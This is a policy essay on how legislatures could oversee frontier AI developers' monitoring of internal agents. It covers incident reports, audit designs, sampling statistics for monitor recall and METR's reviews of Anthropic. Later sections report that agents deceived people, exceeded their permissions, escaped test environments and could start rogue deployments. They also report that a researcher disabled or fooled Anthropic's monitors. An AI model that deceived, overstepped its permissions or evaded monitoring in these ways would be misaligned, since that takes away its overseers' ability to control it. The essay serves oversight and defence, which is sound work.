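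Article 112 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to report to the European Parliament by August 2028 on whether its AI Office has enough powers and resources. The Commission must also send Parliament a wider review of the Act a year later and every four years after that. These reports could lead Parliament to give the AI Office more inspectors, but they need not cover incidents or monitoring at particular developers.

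### What a total hides

Removing names works well when a report covers thousands of hospitals, but badly when it covers five AI developers. Suppose the five report 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 incidents in one year, and 10, 1, 1, 0 and 0 the next. The total is 12 both times, so a legislator who sees only the total would conclude that nothing had changed, even though four companies had improved and one had become much worse.

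A table listing the five companies under code names would show the problem, but journalists would probably soon identify the company that had the bad year. To protect anonymity, an agency might also hide small numbers. Medicare's rules for releasing patient data, for example, generally hide any count from 1 to 10. Applied to the five developers, that rule would hide every count above zero except the totals of 12.

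A total can also reveal more to a company's rivals than to legislators. If only two companies report incidents in a given year, each can subtract its own number from the total and learn the other's.

There are good reasons to withhold some of this information. Details of a gap in a company's monitoring could help attackers, and details of how a monitor works could help competitors. Companies may also write franker reports if they don't expect legislators to question their executives about them in public.

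The security argument for withholding details is strong while the gap remains open but much weaker after the company has closed it, so an agency could publish the details after a delay. Trade secrecy is a poor reason to withhold the number of incidents, which does not reveal how a company trains its models. The argument that confidentiality encourages frankness is strongest for near misses, which companies often have no duty to report. If naming companies made them stop reporting near misses voluntarily, legislators could end up knowing less.

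Anonymous totals are a particular problem for California, because SB 53 is supposed to produce evidence for the next law. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and their co-authors want the state to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. But the Office of Emergency Services could receive enough information and still pass on too little for legislators to write the next law.

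### How Congress learns about nuclear incidents

Congress already learns where serious incidents happen in another dangerous industry, nuclear energy. Since the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had to tell Congress about each "abnormal occurrence", an unscheduled event that it considers significant for public health or safety. The reports were originally quarterly and are now annual. For each event, the NRC must give the date and place, the nature and probable consequences, the causes, and any action taken to prevent a recurrence. It must also make the basic facts as widely available to the public as reasonably possible within 15 days of learning of an event.

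The NRC publishes its reporting criteria in advance. An accidental dose of 250 millisieverts to an adult qualifies, which is five times the normal annual limit for a radiation worker. So does a power plant that exceeds a safety limit in its license. A medical error qualifies if the patient receives a large dose that differs enough from the prescribed treatment. Recent reports have typically listed around a dozen occurrences or fewer, most of them medical. The NRC also updates earlier entries when it learns more, and can describe events that fell short of the criteria but attracted public concern.

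An equivalent AI report could include any event in which an agent reached an outside computer without permission and the developer took more than a day to notice. The attack on Hugging Face would then have its own entry, giving the date, the cause and what OpenAI changed afterwards. Legislators would learn far more from such entries than from a count of incidents.

The comparison has limits. There is no agreed unit for measuring loss of control of a model, as there is for radiation. The NRC also has its own inspectors at nuclear plants, so it doesn't rely entirely on operators' reports. The Under Secretary would depend much more on the developers, at least until the first IVO assessments arrived. Neither difference is a reason to leave out the date, company and cause of an incident that the company has already admitted.

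### Other ways to find out

A legislator who wants more than the annual report has several options, which differ in how much they reveal and how easily someone can misuse the results. The ratings in the table are inferred.

| Channel | What a member could learn | Risk of leaks | Risk of political use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Totals, broad findings and anything the company did not redact | None | Moderate, since anyone can quote a total without its context |
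| Confidential annex | Figures for named companies and details of unfixed problems | Moderate | Low, unless someone leaks part of it |
| Closed briefing | Answers to follow-up questions | Moderate | Moderate, since members can describe it selectively and few people can contradict them |
| Audit office with access to records | Whether the reported figures match the underlying records | Low | Low, though legislators choose what it studies |
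| Public hearing | How executives explain their decisions | Low | High |
| Subpoena | Original logs, messages and dashboard records | High | High |

A confidential annex would be the easiest addition to the FRONTIER Act's yearly report. The bill already allows a classified annex for emergency orders, but classification protects only national security information, and much of what a developer wants to hide is merely commercially sensitive. So Congress would need a separate rule on who may read the confidential annex and whether they may take notes.

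Subpoenas are the most powerful option because a committee can demand the records themselves and does not have to accept trade secrecy as a reason to withhold them. They are also the most dangerous option for a company with real secrets, because the Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution or lawsuits over what they say in legislative proceedings. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record, and the Supreme Court later ruled that he could not be questioned about it. A member who read a description of an unmonitored AI system into the record would have the same protection.

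Detailed records are valuable but easy to misread, as a recent case shows. On 19 November 2026 the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Brian Mast, released records of the Commerce Department's licenses for selling AI chips to China. According to Lau and colleagues, the department had approved nearly 880,000 chips, including 150,000 for the technology company Tencent. Those figures helped Congress question the policy. But none of the approved chips had shipped by May, so anyone who saw only the total could have thought that China already had them. People could similarly misread an incident count released without the number of agent sessions.

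AI companies should expect more demands of this sort in 2027. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats and allied groups plan to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents, and that Senator Ed Markey joked about planting "new forests" to supply the paper for subpoenas. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, though some incoming committee leaders oppose one because they want to keep authority over the subject. A single panel could develop expertise and keep confidential material among fewer people. If several committees investigate the same company, each will need its own copy of the records.

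### Who would interpret the reports

Most members of Congress and most of their staff could not tell from a monitoring log whether a company had a problem. They would need someone who works for neither the company nor its regulator to explain the figures.

The GAO is probably the best candidate. It has had a dedicated science and technology team since 2019 and has a general right to see federal agencies' records. A committee could ask it to read the IVO assessments held by the Commerce Department and report whether monitoring was improving across the industry. It could also check whether the Under Secretary's annual summary described the incidents fairly. The GAO has no general right to inspect private companies, and the FRONTIER Act would not give it one, so it could not routinely check the assessments against a developer's logs.

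The Congressional Research Service could answer members' questions and explain technical terms, but it does not conduct audits. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment specialized in such subjects until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. If revived, it could help members understand what a metric measures, but it would need its own experts, and AI companies pay far more than Congress does. Congress could also commission an outside panel to review a particular company, as it did for Boeing.

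Some House members have started organizing their own help. The new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus has more than two dozen members from both parties. According to Lau and colleagues, after an AI system malfunctions or is attacked, the caucus plans to use members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community to work out the cause. That could be faster than waiting for a GAO study. But the contacts who know most about an incident will often work for the company responsible, so the caucus would still need the reviewer's account to compare with what those contacts say.

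State legislatures have fewer specialists. The California State Auditor can examine state agencies at a legislative committee's request, so it could check whether the Office of Emergency Services had left serious incidents out of its summary. The auditor would probably need to hire outside experts to judge whether a developer's figures made sense.

### A one-page report to a committee

The table below is an illustration in which the developer, the reviewer and all the figures are invented. It covers January to June 2028 and compares the results with the previous six months.

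| | Agent sessions monitored | Alerts read within 24 hours | Unauthorized connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Definition** | Internal agent sessions in which a monitoring tool read the full transcript | Alerts marked as read by a person within 24 hours | Monitored sessions in which an agent reached a computer outside its permitted environment |
| **Result and denominator** | 4.5 million of 6 million sessions (75%) | 8,100 of 9,000 alerts (90%) | 18 in 4.5 million monitored sessions (4 per million) |
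| **Coverage** | One research team keeps separate logs, and its sessions are missing from the 6 million | Only alerts from the 75% of sessions monitored | Only the 75% of sessions monitored |
| **Previous six months** | 2.7 million of 3 million (90%) | 4,750 of 5,000 (95%) | 27 in 2.7 million (10 per million) |
| **Restatement** | None | None | The last report gave 9 instead of 27, because the company had counted groups of related sessions as single events |
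| **Reviewer's finding** | The figures match the logs. The share fell because the company launched a new agent tool without monitoring | In a sample of 200 alerts marked as read in time, staff had closed 12 without opening them | The count matches the logs. Nobody knows what happened in the other sessions |
| **Developer's reply** | It will monitor the new tool by 30 September | It has disabled the button that closes alerts in bulk | It accepts the correction and considers the unmonitored sessions low-risk |

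The company could truthfully announce that it monitored two-thirds more sessions than before, but total sessions grew faster, and the number of unmonitored sessions rose from 300,000 to 1.5 million. If staff never opened 6 percent of the alerts marked as read in time, as the reviewer's sample suggests, then the share of alerts read in time was about 85 percent instead of 90.

The restatement reverses the trend in the third column. With the corrected count, unauthorized connections fell from 10 per million sessions to 4. The old count of 9 would have shown a rise from 3.3 per million to 4. The fall applies only to sessions that the company monitored. If agents behaved the same way in the other 1.5 million, about six more unauthorized connections went unseen. The number may be higher, because a new tool could easily be riskier than the old ones.

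Most of this page could be public, since it does not reveal how the monitor works. The committee might keep the detail about the new tool in a confidential annex until the company starts monitoring the tool in September. In the meantime, members could ask the company in a closed briefing who approved the launch and whether that person knew the tool was unmonitored.

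## How a review would be carried out

To fill in a page like the one above, a reviewer would have to count sessions, inspect alerts and question the people who handle them. No American law describes how to do this. The most detailed guidance comes from three design studies published between May 2025 and September 2026. Two deal mainly with reviews that companies accept voluntarily, so a legislature would have to adapt parts of their advice.

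### Three designs

In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) describe the narrowest review, which checks only whether a company follows its own framework. They sort the possible evidence into four tiers. Structural evidence includes organization charts and board minutes, procedural evidence includes internal reports, and operational evidence includes staff interviews. Technical evidence, which they rate as highly confidential, includes system logs and the "tools and dashboards" that staff use to observe models.

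Companies could choose from three versions of the review. In the minimal version, a large accounting firm reads only the structural evidence. A more ambitious version adds procedures and interviews. The reviewer sees dashboards and logs only in the comprehensive version, so a company could truthfully announce that it had passed an independent compliance review even if no outsider had looked at its monitoring.

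In favor of these reviews, they argue that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and that outsiders notice lapses a company has overlooked. They also acknowledge several drawbacks. Reviews take staff time and money, which burdens small companies most. Reviewers can leak secrets, and one study they cite found 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. A reviewer can also wrongly clear a company, which creates a false sense of security.

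Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because an auditor who looks only at a public chatbot might correctly conclude that it is well controlled but miss an internal research model that has wider permissions and little supervision. Their four assurance levels differ in how much the auditor sees and how much could still go wrong. Brundage and colleagues describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

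| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, through a test connection; a few internal documents; key staff | Gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 (moderate) | Months | Samples of training and testing logs; records of incidents and decisions; staff from several teams | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
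| 3 (high) | Several years | Any system, process or decision; detailed logs; internal messages about safety | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 (very high) | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering; sites, through unannounced inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. A reviewer who has to recompute dashboard figures probably needs at least level 2, since level 1 does not normally include logs. A level 2 audit could cost a company at least as much as the maximum Illinois fine for skipping an audit once.

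*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing evaluators in the developer's offices with roughly the same access as its own risk staff. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to this arrangement. The paper argues that monitoring depends on live systems that a company changes constantly, and that a copy built for remote testers may not match the original. Working on site also lets the company protect its secrets with locked rooms and company laptops instead of sending access credentials over the internet. At a minimum, the evaluators would examine how the company monitors its internal agents, what it prevents them from doing, and whether its models behave as intended.

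Most of the acknowledged drawbacks come from giving evaluators this access. Evaluators may overhear trade secrets, and a court may order them to hand over what they have written. Hosting them takes time from engineers, lawyers and security staff, and the few qualified organizations would have less time for other testing. Under a voluntary scheme, developers who take part could also face legal and reputational risks that those who refuse would avoid, but a mandate would remove that disadvantage.

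Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block publication of the findings. The clause might persuade a reluctant company to volunteer for a review, but it would defeat the purpose of a mandatory one. The steps below combine the three studies' advice with some inference about what a review of dashboards would need.

### Scope, criteria and the list of metrics

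The reviewer should start from a list of every model and agent tool that ran during the period, including those the company never released, and record why any are excluded from the review. In a mandatory review, the law or the regulator should set the minimum scope, because otherwise a company could negotiate to exclude a troublesome research team. Brundage and colleagues would also let auditors widen the scope when they find something unexpected.

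The next step is to set the criteria. Homewood and colleagues suggest translating each promise in a framework into controls, which are specific practices a reviewer can check. A promise to monitor internal agents might become three controls: no new agent tool launches until a monitor can read its transcripts, a person opens every serious alert within 24 hours, and staff test each change to the filters before using it. The reviewer then tests a random selection of controls.

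In their version, the company or a firm it hires writes the controls beforehand. This is efficient, but it lets the company choose tests it knows it will pass. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to define their own metrics and criteria. A reasonable compromise would be for the company to draft the controls and the reviewer to add to them. If a promise is too vague to test, the reviewer should report that compliance cannot be determined rather than record a pass.

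Brundage and colleagues also recommend pre-registration, the scientific practice of writing down questions, measures and criteria for success before seeing any results. For a dashboard review, this would mean defining a "serious event" before anyone knows how many there were. Otherwise the company has an incentive to argue for a narrower definition if the count is high.

The company should then hand over a list of every metric its dashboards displayed during the period, including any it dropped. Each entry would give the metric's definition, data source and threshold, who sees the figure, and the date and reason for every change. The restated count of unauthorized connections in the committee report above shows how much a definition can matter. The list should also cover changes to monitors and filters. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic has acknowledged that it occasionally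 updates its filters without evaluating the effect on recall, the share of real problems the system flags.

A reviewer can check whether the list of metrics is complete by comparing it with slides from the meetings where executives made decisions. If a metric appears in the slides but not on the list, the developer should explain why.

### Recomputing the figures and testing the monitors

The reviewer draws a random sample of sessions from the raw logs and repeats the company's calculations. The company should not choose the sample or supply a cleaned-up export, since either could leave out cases that reflect badly on it.

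The denominator is usually harder to check than the numerator, because a sample of logs cannot include a session that nobody logged. The reviewer therefore needs a separate record to compare with the logs. Brundage and colleagues propose compute accounting, which tracks how a company uses its computing power to reveal undisclosed activity. If agents used 12 percent more computing power than the logged sessions account for, the reviewer should ask what else was running. However, full compute accounting is technically difficult, and at the lower assurance levels auditors would have to trust many of the company's claims about its computing.

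Coverage also needs a breakdown by type of activity. Charnock and colleagues warn that a company can have high coverage in one category and serious gaps in another. They would separately examine agents with access to model weights, training infrastructure or the systems that run the company's products. They would also send test sessions through the live system to see whether a monitor reads them, and try to make an agent's activity bypass the monitor.

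The reviewer tests the monitors by planting sessions constructed to contain harmful conduct, some of it disguised. The test also needs harmless sessions, because a monitor can catch more real problems simply by flagging more of everything. With 9 million monitored sessions, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent would produce about 9,000 needless alerts.

Planted cases can set off false emergencies or disrupt real work. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers could tag the test traffic so that staff can filter out the alerts it triggers. But if the people who handle alerts can see the tag, the test no longer measures how they respond, so only a designated liaison should know which cases are planted. The company should also agree not to keep the test cases or train on them, because otherwise the monitor could do well the next year only because it had learned the previous year's test.

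### What a clean sample can prove

A hypothetical company ran 10 million agent sessions in six months. Its monitors read 9 million of them, or 90 percent, and flagged 40 serious events. The company's dashboard shows 40 events, and the reviewer wants to know how many the monitors missed.

The obvious method is to read a random sample of monitored sessions that raised no alert. If a reviewer reads 3,000 of them and finds no serious event, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate of such events is about 0.1 percent. At that rate, the chance of drawing 3,000 clean sessions would be (1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. This is an example of the rule of three, which puts the upper bound at about 3 ÷ *n* after *n* clean draws.

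Even 0.1 percent of 9 million is 9,000 missed events. The clean sample is consistent with a monitor that caught every serious event, but also with one that caught only 40 out of 9,040, or less than half a percent.

To show that the monitors missed no more than 40 events, and so caught at least half, the reviewer would have to lower the upper bound to 40 in 9 million. This would mean reading about 675,000 sessions without finding a missed event. At five minutes per session, that would take one person about 28 years of full-time work.

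AI models could do most of the reading, but they are expensive and make mistakes. Charnock and colleagues report that AI-assisted analysis of about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries from the attack on Hugging Face cost roughly $400,000. If a reader, human or AI, recognizes only 80 percent of serious events, the upper bound on missed events implied by the 3,000 clean sessions rises from 9,000 to 11,250.

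Reviewers can estimate recall with much less work by planting cases. If the monitors catch 90 of 100 planted cases, recall is 90 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 82 to 95 percent. If real events resemble the planted ones, about 44 events occurred, of which the monitors flagged 40 and missed about 4. Across the confidence interval, the estimate of missed events ranges from about 2 to 9.

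Recall measured on planted cases holds only for the kinds of misconduct that the reviewer planted. For example, 80 serious events might take place, 40 of them similar to the planted cases and 40 of a kind nobody had thought of. If the monitors catch 36 of the familiar events and 4 of the unfamiliar ones, the dashboard will show 40 events. The planted cases will give a recall of 90 percent, but the true recall will be 50 percent.

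The reviewer can learn more from 3,000 real sessions by sampling from those where an event would do the most damage. If agents had access to model weights in 50,000 of the sessions, and the reviewer checked 3,000 of those and found no missed events, the upper bound for that group would be about 50 missed events. Sampling this way would catch some kinds of event that the planted cases did not cover, but it would provide no information about the other 8.95 million sessions.

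Neither method covers the million sessions that no monitor read. If serious events were as common in those sessions as in the rest, monitors with 90 percent recall would catch 81 percent of all serious events, because only 90 percent of the events would occur in monitored sessions. The reviewer can sample the unmonitored sessions if the company kept logs of them. Otherwise, the reviewer should state in the report that the number of events in those sessions is unknown.

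A reviewer could accurately write "We checked 3,000 sessions and found no missed events", but most legislators would take that as proof that the monitors work. So the reviewer should give the upper bound of 9,000 in the same sentence.

### From alerts to decisions

A monitor can raise correct alerts that the company then ignores. To check for this, the reviewer takes a random set of alerts and records when the monitor raised each one, who opened it, what they concluded and what the company did next. The set should include alerts that automatic filters discarded, since no person may have seen them. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic has not extensively evaluated the stages of its system in which software summarizes flagged activity and people review it. Tracing alerts in this way would have uncovered the 12 unopened alerts in the committee report above.

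The reviewer can also work backward from decisions. If executives approved a new agent tool in April, the reviewer can retrieve the release checklist, the minutes, and the dashboard as it looked on the day of the approval. The reviewer might find that nobody looked at the coverage figure, or that it was a month old. The reviewer should do the same with any incident that the company first heard about from an outsider, and look for the alert that should have warned the company.

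Evaluators can rarely tell from records why people acted as they did. A log may show that an employee closed 300 alerts in an hour, but only the employee can explain that a manager wanted the queue empty before a launch. Charnock and colleagues recommend interviews, questionnaires, demonstrations and sitting in on meetings. An evaluator who watches someone handle an alert may learn of steps missing from the written procedures.

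However, employees may not speak freely. Homewood and colleagues list several reasons, including fear of retaliation, loyalty to colleagues and doubts about whether speaking up will change anything. Some employees may also worry about breaking confidentiality agreements or stand to gain financially from a successful launch. Private interviews and anonymous surveys would help, as would a clear statement from management about what staff are allowed to disclose. A statute could also override confidentiality agreements for anything an employee tells the reviewer. Even then, members of a three-person team who all know about the same problem will have trouble staying anonymous.

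### The reply, the report and the follow-up

Before the report is final, the developer should have a short, fixed period to correct errors. For example, if the draft says that 12 alerts went unread and the developer replies that staff read them in another program, the reviewer should check that program's records and remove the finding if they confirm this. But if the developer argues that its unmonitored sessions are low-risk, that argument belongs in its published reply, and the reviewer should not delete anything because of it. Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to document the company's objections and send unresolved disputes to a process such as arbitration, so that the disputes do not delay the audit.

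They also want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. For instance, if a research team withheld its logs, the auditor could count all its sessions as unmonitored. That would give the company a strong incentive to produce the logs.

The report should include its scope and exclusions, the assurance level, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them, and any recommendations. Another auditor with the same access should be able to repeat the main steps. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information but could not remove findings for being unfavorable, and the evaluators would say whether any redaction affected their conclusions.

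After publication, the developer would say which recommendations it accepts, when it will carry them out and why it rejects the others. Charnock and colleagues would make a named senior employee accountable for this, with serious or unresolved problems going to the board. They see a role for government when the company's own governance has failed, but think that role may be hard to establish while assessments remain voluntary. A statute could establish it directly.

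Homewood and colleagues consider whether a company that fails a review should delay new models until it complies. A delay gives the company a strong reason to fix the problem, but also a reason to choose the fastest fix over the best one. The reviewer should therefore test the fix with new planted cases, because the company may have adjusted its monitor to catch only the old ones.

### Periodic or continuous review

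If a monitoring fault begins at a random time and the company doesn't notice it, the fault will last six months on average before the next annual review. With quarterly reviews, the average falls to about six weeks. Whether the shorter delay justifies the expense depends on how quickly the company's systems change and how much damage an agent could do in the meantime.

Homewood and colleagues recommend an annual review even in their comprehensive version, because the benefits of more frequent reviews may not outweigh the costs. They acknowledge that staff may follow the rules more carefully when they know a reviewer is coming, which they call "review-time behavior". Sixteen months later, after agents had broken out of several developers' test environments, Charnock and colleagues conclude that continuous assessment is probably already justified. An evaluator who stays on can investigate an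 incident the same day and check whether a fix still works after the next update.

Evaluators who are permanently based at a developer may grow too friendly with the people they assess, so Charnock et al. suggest that colleagues who do not work there should periodically check the evaluators' findings. The developer might also start to rely on the evaluators to find its mistakes and put less effort into finding them itself.

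Brundage and colleagues make the most practical proposal for timing, which is to review most often what changes fastest. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, with an extra review after a new release or a serious incident. Software would continuously check for changes to the setup of the company's systems. Auditors would also attach conditions to each conclusion, so that it lapses when the facts behind it change. For example, a finding that a company monitors 90 percent of its sessions would expire when the company launched a popular new agent tool. The field has not agreed on how large a change should make a conclusion lapse, so a law would need to set a threshold, such as a 10 percent rise in sessions.

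A reviewer could check a dashboard continuously without permanently stationing staff at every developer. The company could automatically send the reviewer a few daily counts, such as sessions run, sessions monitored and alerts left unread. The reviewer could then ask for the logs of a randomly chosen day without warning, much as food and drug inspectors make unannounced visits. This would make it risky for the company to tidy up its figures before an annual visit, and would cost far less than a full audit every quarter. The FRONTIER Act's regular and supplemental reports are closer to this arrangement than the annual Illinois audit is.

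### Metrics fixed in statute or set by rule

A legislature also has to decide whether to write the metrics into the statute or let an agency set them by rule. Metrics fixed in statute would let legislators compare results from 2028 with those from 2032. Companies would know in advance what to record, and an agency under pressure from industry could not quietly drop an embarrassing metric.

The disadvantage of standards is that they become outdated. Brundage and colleagues point out that traditional standards take years to update, while AI capabilities can change within months. A law passed in 2023 might well have required developers to count chatbot conversations but left out agents.

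They also cite Goodhart's law, the observation that people who have to meet a target tend to work on the number instead of the outcome it was supposed to measure. The company in the sampling example could raise its coverage from 90 to 95 percent by running another 10 million trivial sessions and monitoring all of them, but a million sessions would still go unmonitored. A company that has to read its alerts within 24 hours could make its monitors less sensitive so that they produce fewer alerts.

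Setting metrics by rule does not solve this problem, because companies can game any metric they know about. They can also lobby the agency over definitions, and frequent changes would make trends hard to follow. It works better to pair figures so that manipulating one shows up in the other. Coverage should appear next to the number of unmonitored sessions, which the 10 million trivial sessions would not change. The speed of reading alerts should appear next to recall, which would fall if the monitors became less sensitive. Reviewers should also keep their planted cases secret and replace them regularly.

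Under the FRONTIER Act and California's SB 813, each verifier proposes its own metrics. This flexibility encourages better methods, but one verifier might measure coverage by sessions and another by hours of agent activity. A committee could not then tell which of two developers watches its agents more closely, unless the government also set some common definitions.

Brundage and colleagues recommend durable goals with practices that evolve. A statute could state the goals as permanent questions: how much agent activity goes unmonitored, how many serious events the monitors miss, how long detection takes, and whether anyone acts on the alerts. The agency would define the units, minimum samples and types of planted cases by rule, and update them as models change. Whenever it changed a definition, companies would report the figure under both the old and new versions for a year. If coverage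 rose from 80 to 90 percent under the new definition but stayed at 80 under the old one, legislators would know that the company wasn't monitoring more of its agents' work.

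## What voluntary reviews have found

Outsiders have tried parts of such a review since 2025, always with the developer's consent. The evaluation nonprofit METR did most of the work described here. It found mistakes in how Anthropic reported its evidence, and one of its researchers, working inside the company, got past the monitors with modest effort. Most voluntary reviews have examined written arguments or tested models, and very few have tested a monitoring system in operation.

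According to its *Featured Research*, METR accepts no compensation for assessing risk, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of a model.

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports with detailed arguments about how much danger its models pose. In October 2025 it finished the first, a pilot on whether Claude Opus 4 might contribute to a catastrophe by acting against its developer's intentions (Anthropic, 2025). METR (2025) reviewed the report and received the unredacted text, a draft of the company's internal critique and sample data from earlier tests. METR acknowledged that it had to assume Anthropic was answering many questions in good faith, and that its methods would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review. Anthropic largely agreed with the criticisms it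 received, but published the report without settling every disagreement.

The next review concerned the risk of sabotage by a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic shared a draft of its risk report with METR on 11 February 2026, and METR published its findings on 12 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) says that a small team read the passages Anthropic planned to redact, saw a draft of another internal critique and asked the company more than two dozen questions.

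METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, though it was less satisfied with Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had looked for hidden goals mostly by putting the model in artificial scenarios, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use. METR added that it would have been less confident without evidence from outside the report, namely that the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

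Anthropic was monitoring 10 percent of the use of Claude Code, its programming agent, and METR advised it to move closer to 100 percent. If 10 percent means one session in ten, chosen at random, even a perfect monitor would have a 59 percent chance (0.9⁵) of missing all of five harmful sessions. METR also recommended testing the monitoring by having testers attack it.

Anthropic revised its report after reading METR's draft, and METR then dropped two significant criticisms and six minor ones. The revisions it lists change the report's arguments and evidence but not the 10 percent.

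Private answers did not always reassure METR. In one test, the model did much better than earlier models at completing a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and that the true score was probably lower. This disclosure made the model look slightly less dangerous but also led METR to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

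The public version of the report had five redactions. METR thought that publishing the redacted passages would have some downside for Anthropic and tell the public little more about the risk, although the company could have released some information from one of them with little downside. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic has since promised that some external reviewers will see the redacted text and comment on whether the redactions are appropriate.

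### None out of sixteen

METR's next review came closest to checking a figure on a dashboard. Anthropic needed to judge whether Opus 4.6 could automate AI research, which might speed up AI development dangerously. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of them thought it could.

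METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several problems with that result. Five of the 16 respondents initially gave answers that implied more risk. Anthropic followed up with those five and concluded that they had misread the question or changed their minds. But one of them had never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was 15 negative answers and one missing.

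The answer options were a bigger problem than the miscount. The lowest probability employees could choose was "less than 50 percent". If all 16 had thought there was a 40 percent chance that the model met the threshold, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them thought it did. Anthropic also told employees in the survey that its purpose was to help rule a higher risk level in or out, and used the main table to ask about abilities "we don't expect to see". This wording may have nudged employees toward a reassuring answer.

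METR (2026) found the report's evidence inadequate to show that the risk was very low, but agreed with that conclusion because of its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field of research. METR expected Anthropic to correct the count and to use the survey's word, "modest", for the assumed improvements. A compliance audit might have missed the larger problem, since Anthropic did carry out the survey it described.

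METR received the supporting documents on 6 March and published its review of one section nine weeks later, on 8 May. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered. A legislator who read METR's conclusion in May would have learned about a model that was no longer Anthropic's most advanced.

METR did not review the report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic disclosed in its next risk report, in August, that it had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in its filters for such material, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A reviewer who compared the filters' logs with the traffic they were supposed to screen might have found the gap sooner. Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, has had the power to request an outside review of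 any risk report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the Trust had not done so.

A group called MCNAIR later reviewed how Anthropic decided that another model, Claude Mythos 5.1, had not crossed its threshold for replacing or greatly accelerating expert weapons researchers. It urged the company to develop new tests with third parties, run more evaluations with human participants and commission independent risk assessments. As far as MCNAIR knew, Anthropic had last introduced an automated test for this threshold in May. These criticisms concern how Anthropic measures a model's abilities, and better tests of those abilities would not have revealed that a filter was switched off.

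Anthropic could redact sensitive details from both of METR's 2026 reviews and could veto their publication. It did not use the veto. METR rephrased one minor point in the first review to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model, and removed nothing from the second. METR was free to say publicly that the reviews were under way, so outsiders would probably have noticed if one had not been published. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto.

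### Testing the monitors from inside

In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor the company's internal agents, a kind of test METR had recommended. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems, and report that it uncovered several vulnerabilities Anthropic had not known about.

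METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a test in which a METR researcher played the part of a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. According to the report, the monitors would have caught the attack almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Current models do their hardest reasoning in written language, which a monitor can read, so METR thinks today's models would find it very hard to do what its researcher did. That conclusion depends on monitors reading the reasoning and on models continuing to reason in a form that monitors can follow.

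The pilot covered only some of the monitors for internal agents, so even a thorough reviewer could learn very little about activity elsewhere in the company. According to Anthropic's own account, summarized in a letter to the company from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), the earliest of several incidents during its model tests took place in April and went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began searching its test transcripts only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

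### The Frontier Risk Report

METR used the pilot's results in its first Frontier Risk Report, which covered February and March 2026 and came out on 19 May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to nonpublic information, including how the companies used those models. METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without any person's knowledge or permission.

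In the first of the assessment's three parts, METR examined what agents could do, using six benchmarks, information from the companies, and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. The agents could finish some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

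METR then asked whether agents would attempt something harmful. It drew on published incidents, incidents that companies had privately reported to it, and its own tests. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain lasting power.

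Finally, METR considered whether safeguards would stop an attempt. Real monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behavior, but their quality varied, and they could be disabled or fooled. Some of the evidence came from the companies themselves, which said, for example, that they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look readable. Such training might make the reasoning look clear even when it doesn't show what the model is really doing.

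METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

The reassuring part of that conclusion depends on the company knowing there is something to investigate, and OpenAI reportedly did not know this during the July attack. METR's progress report also presents its findings for the four companies together, so a legislator who relied on it could not tell which had the weakest monitoring.

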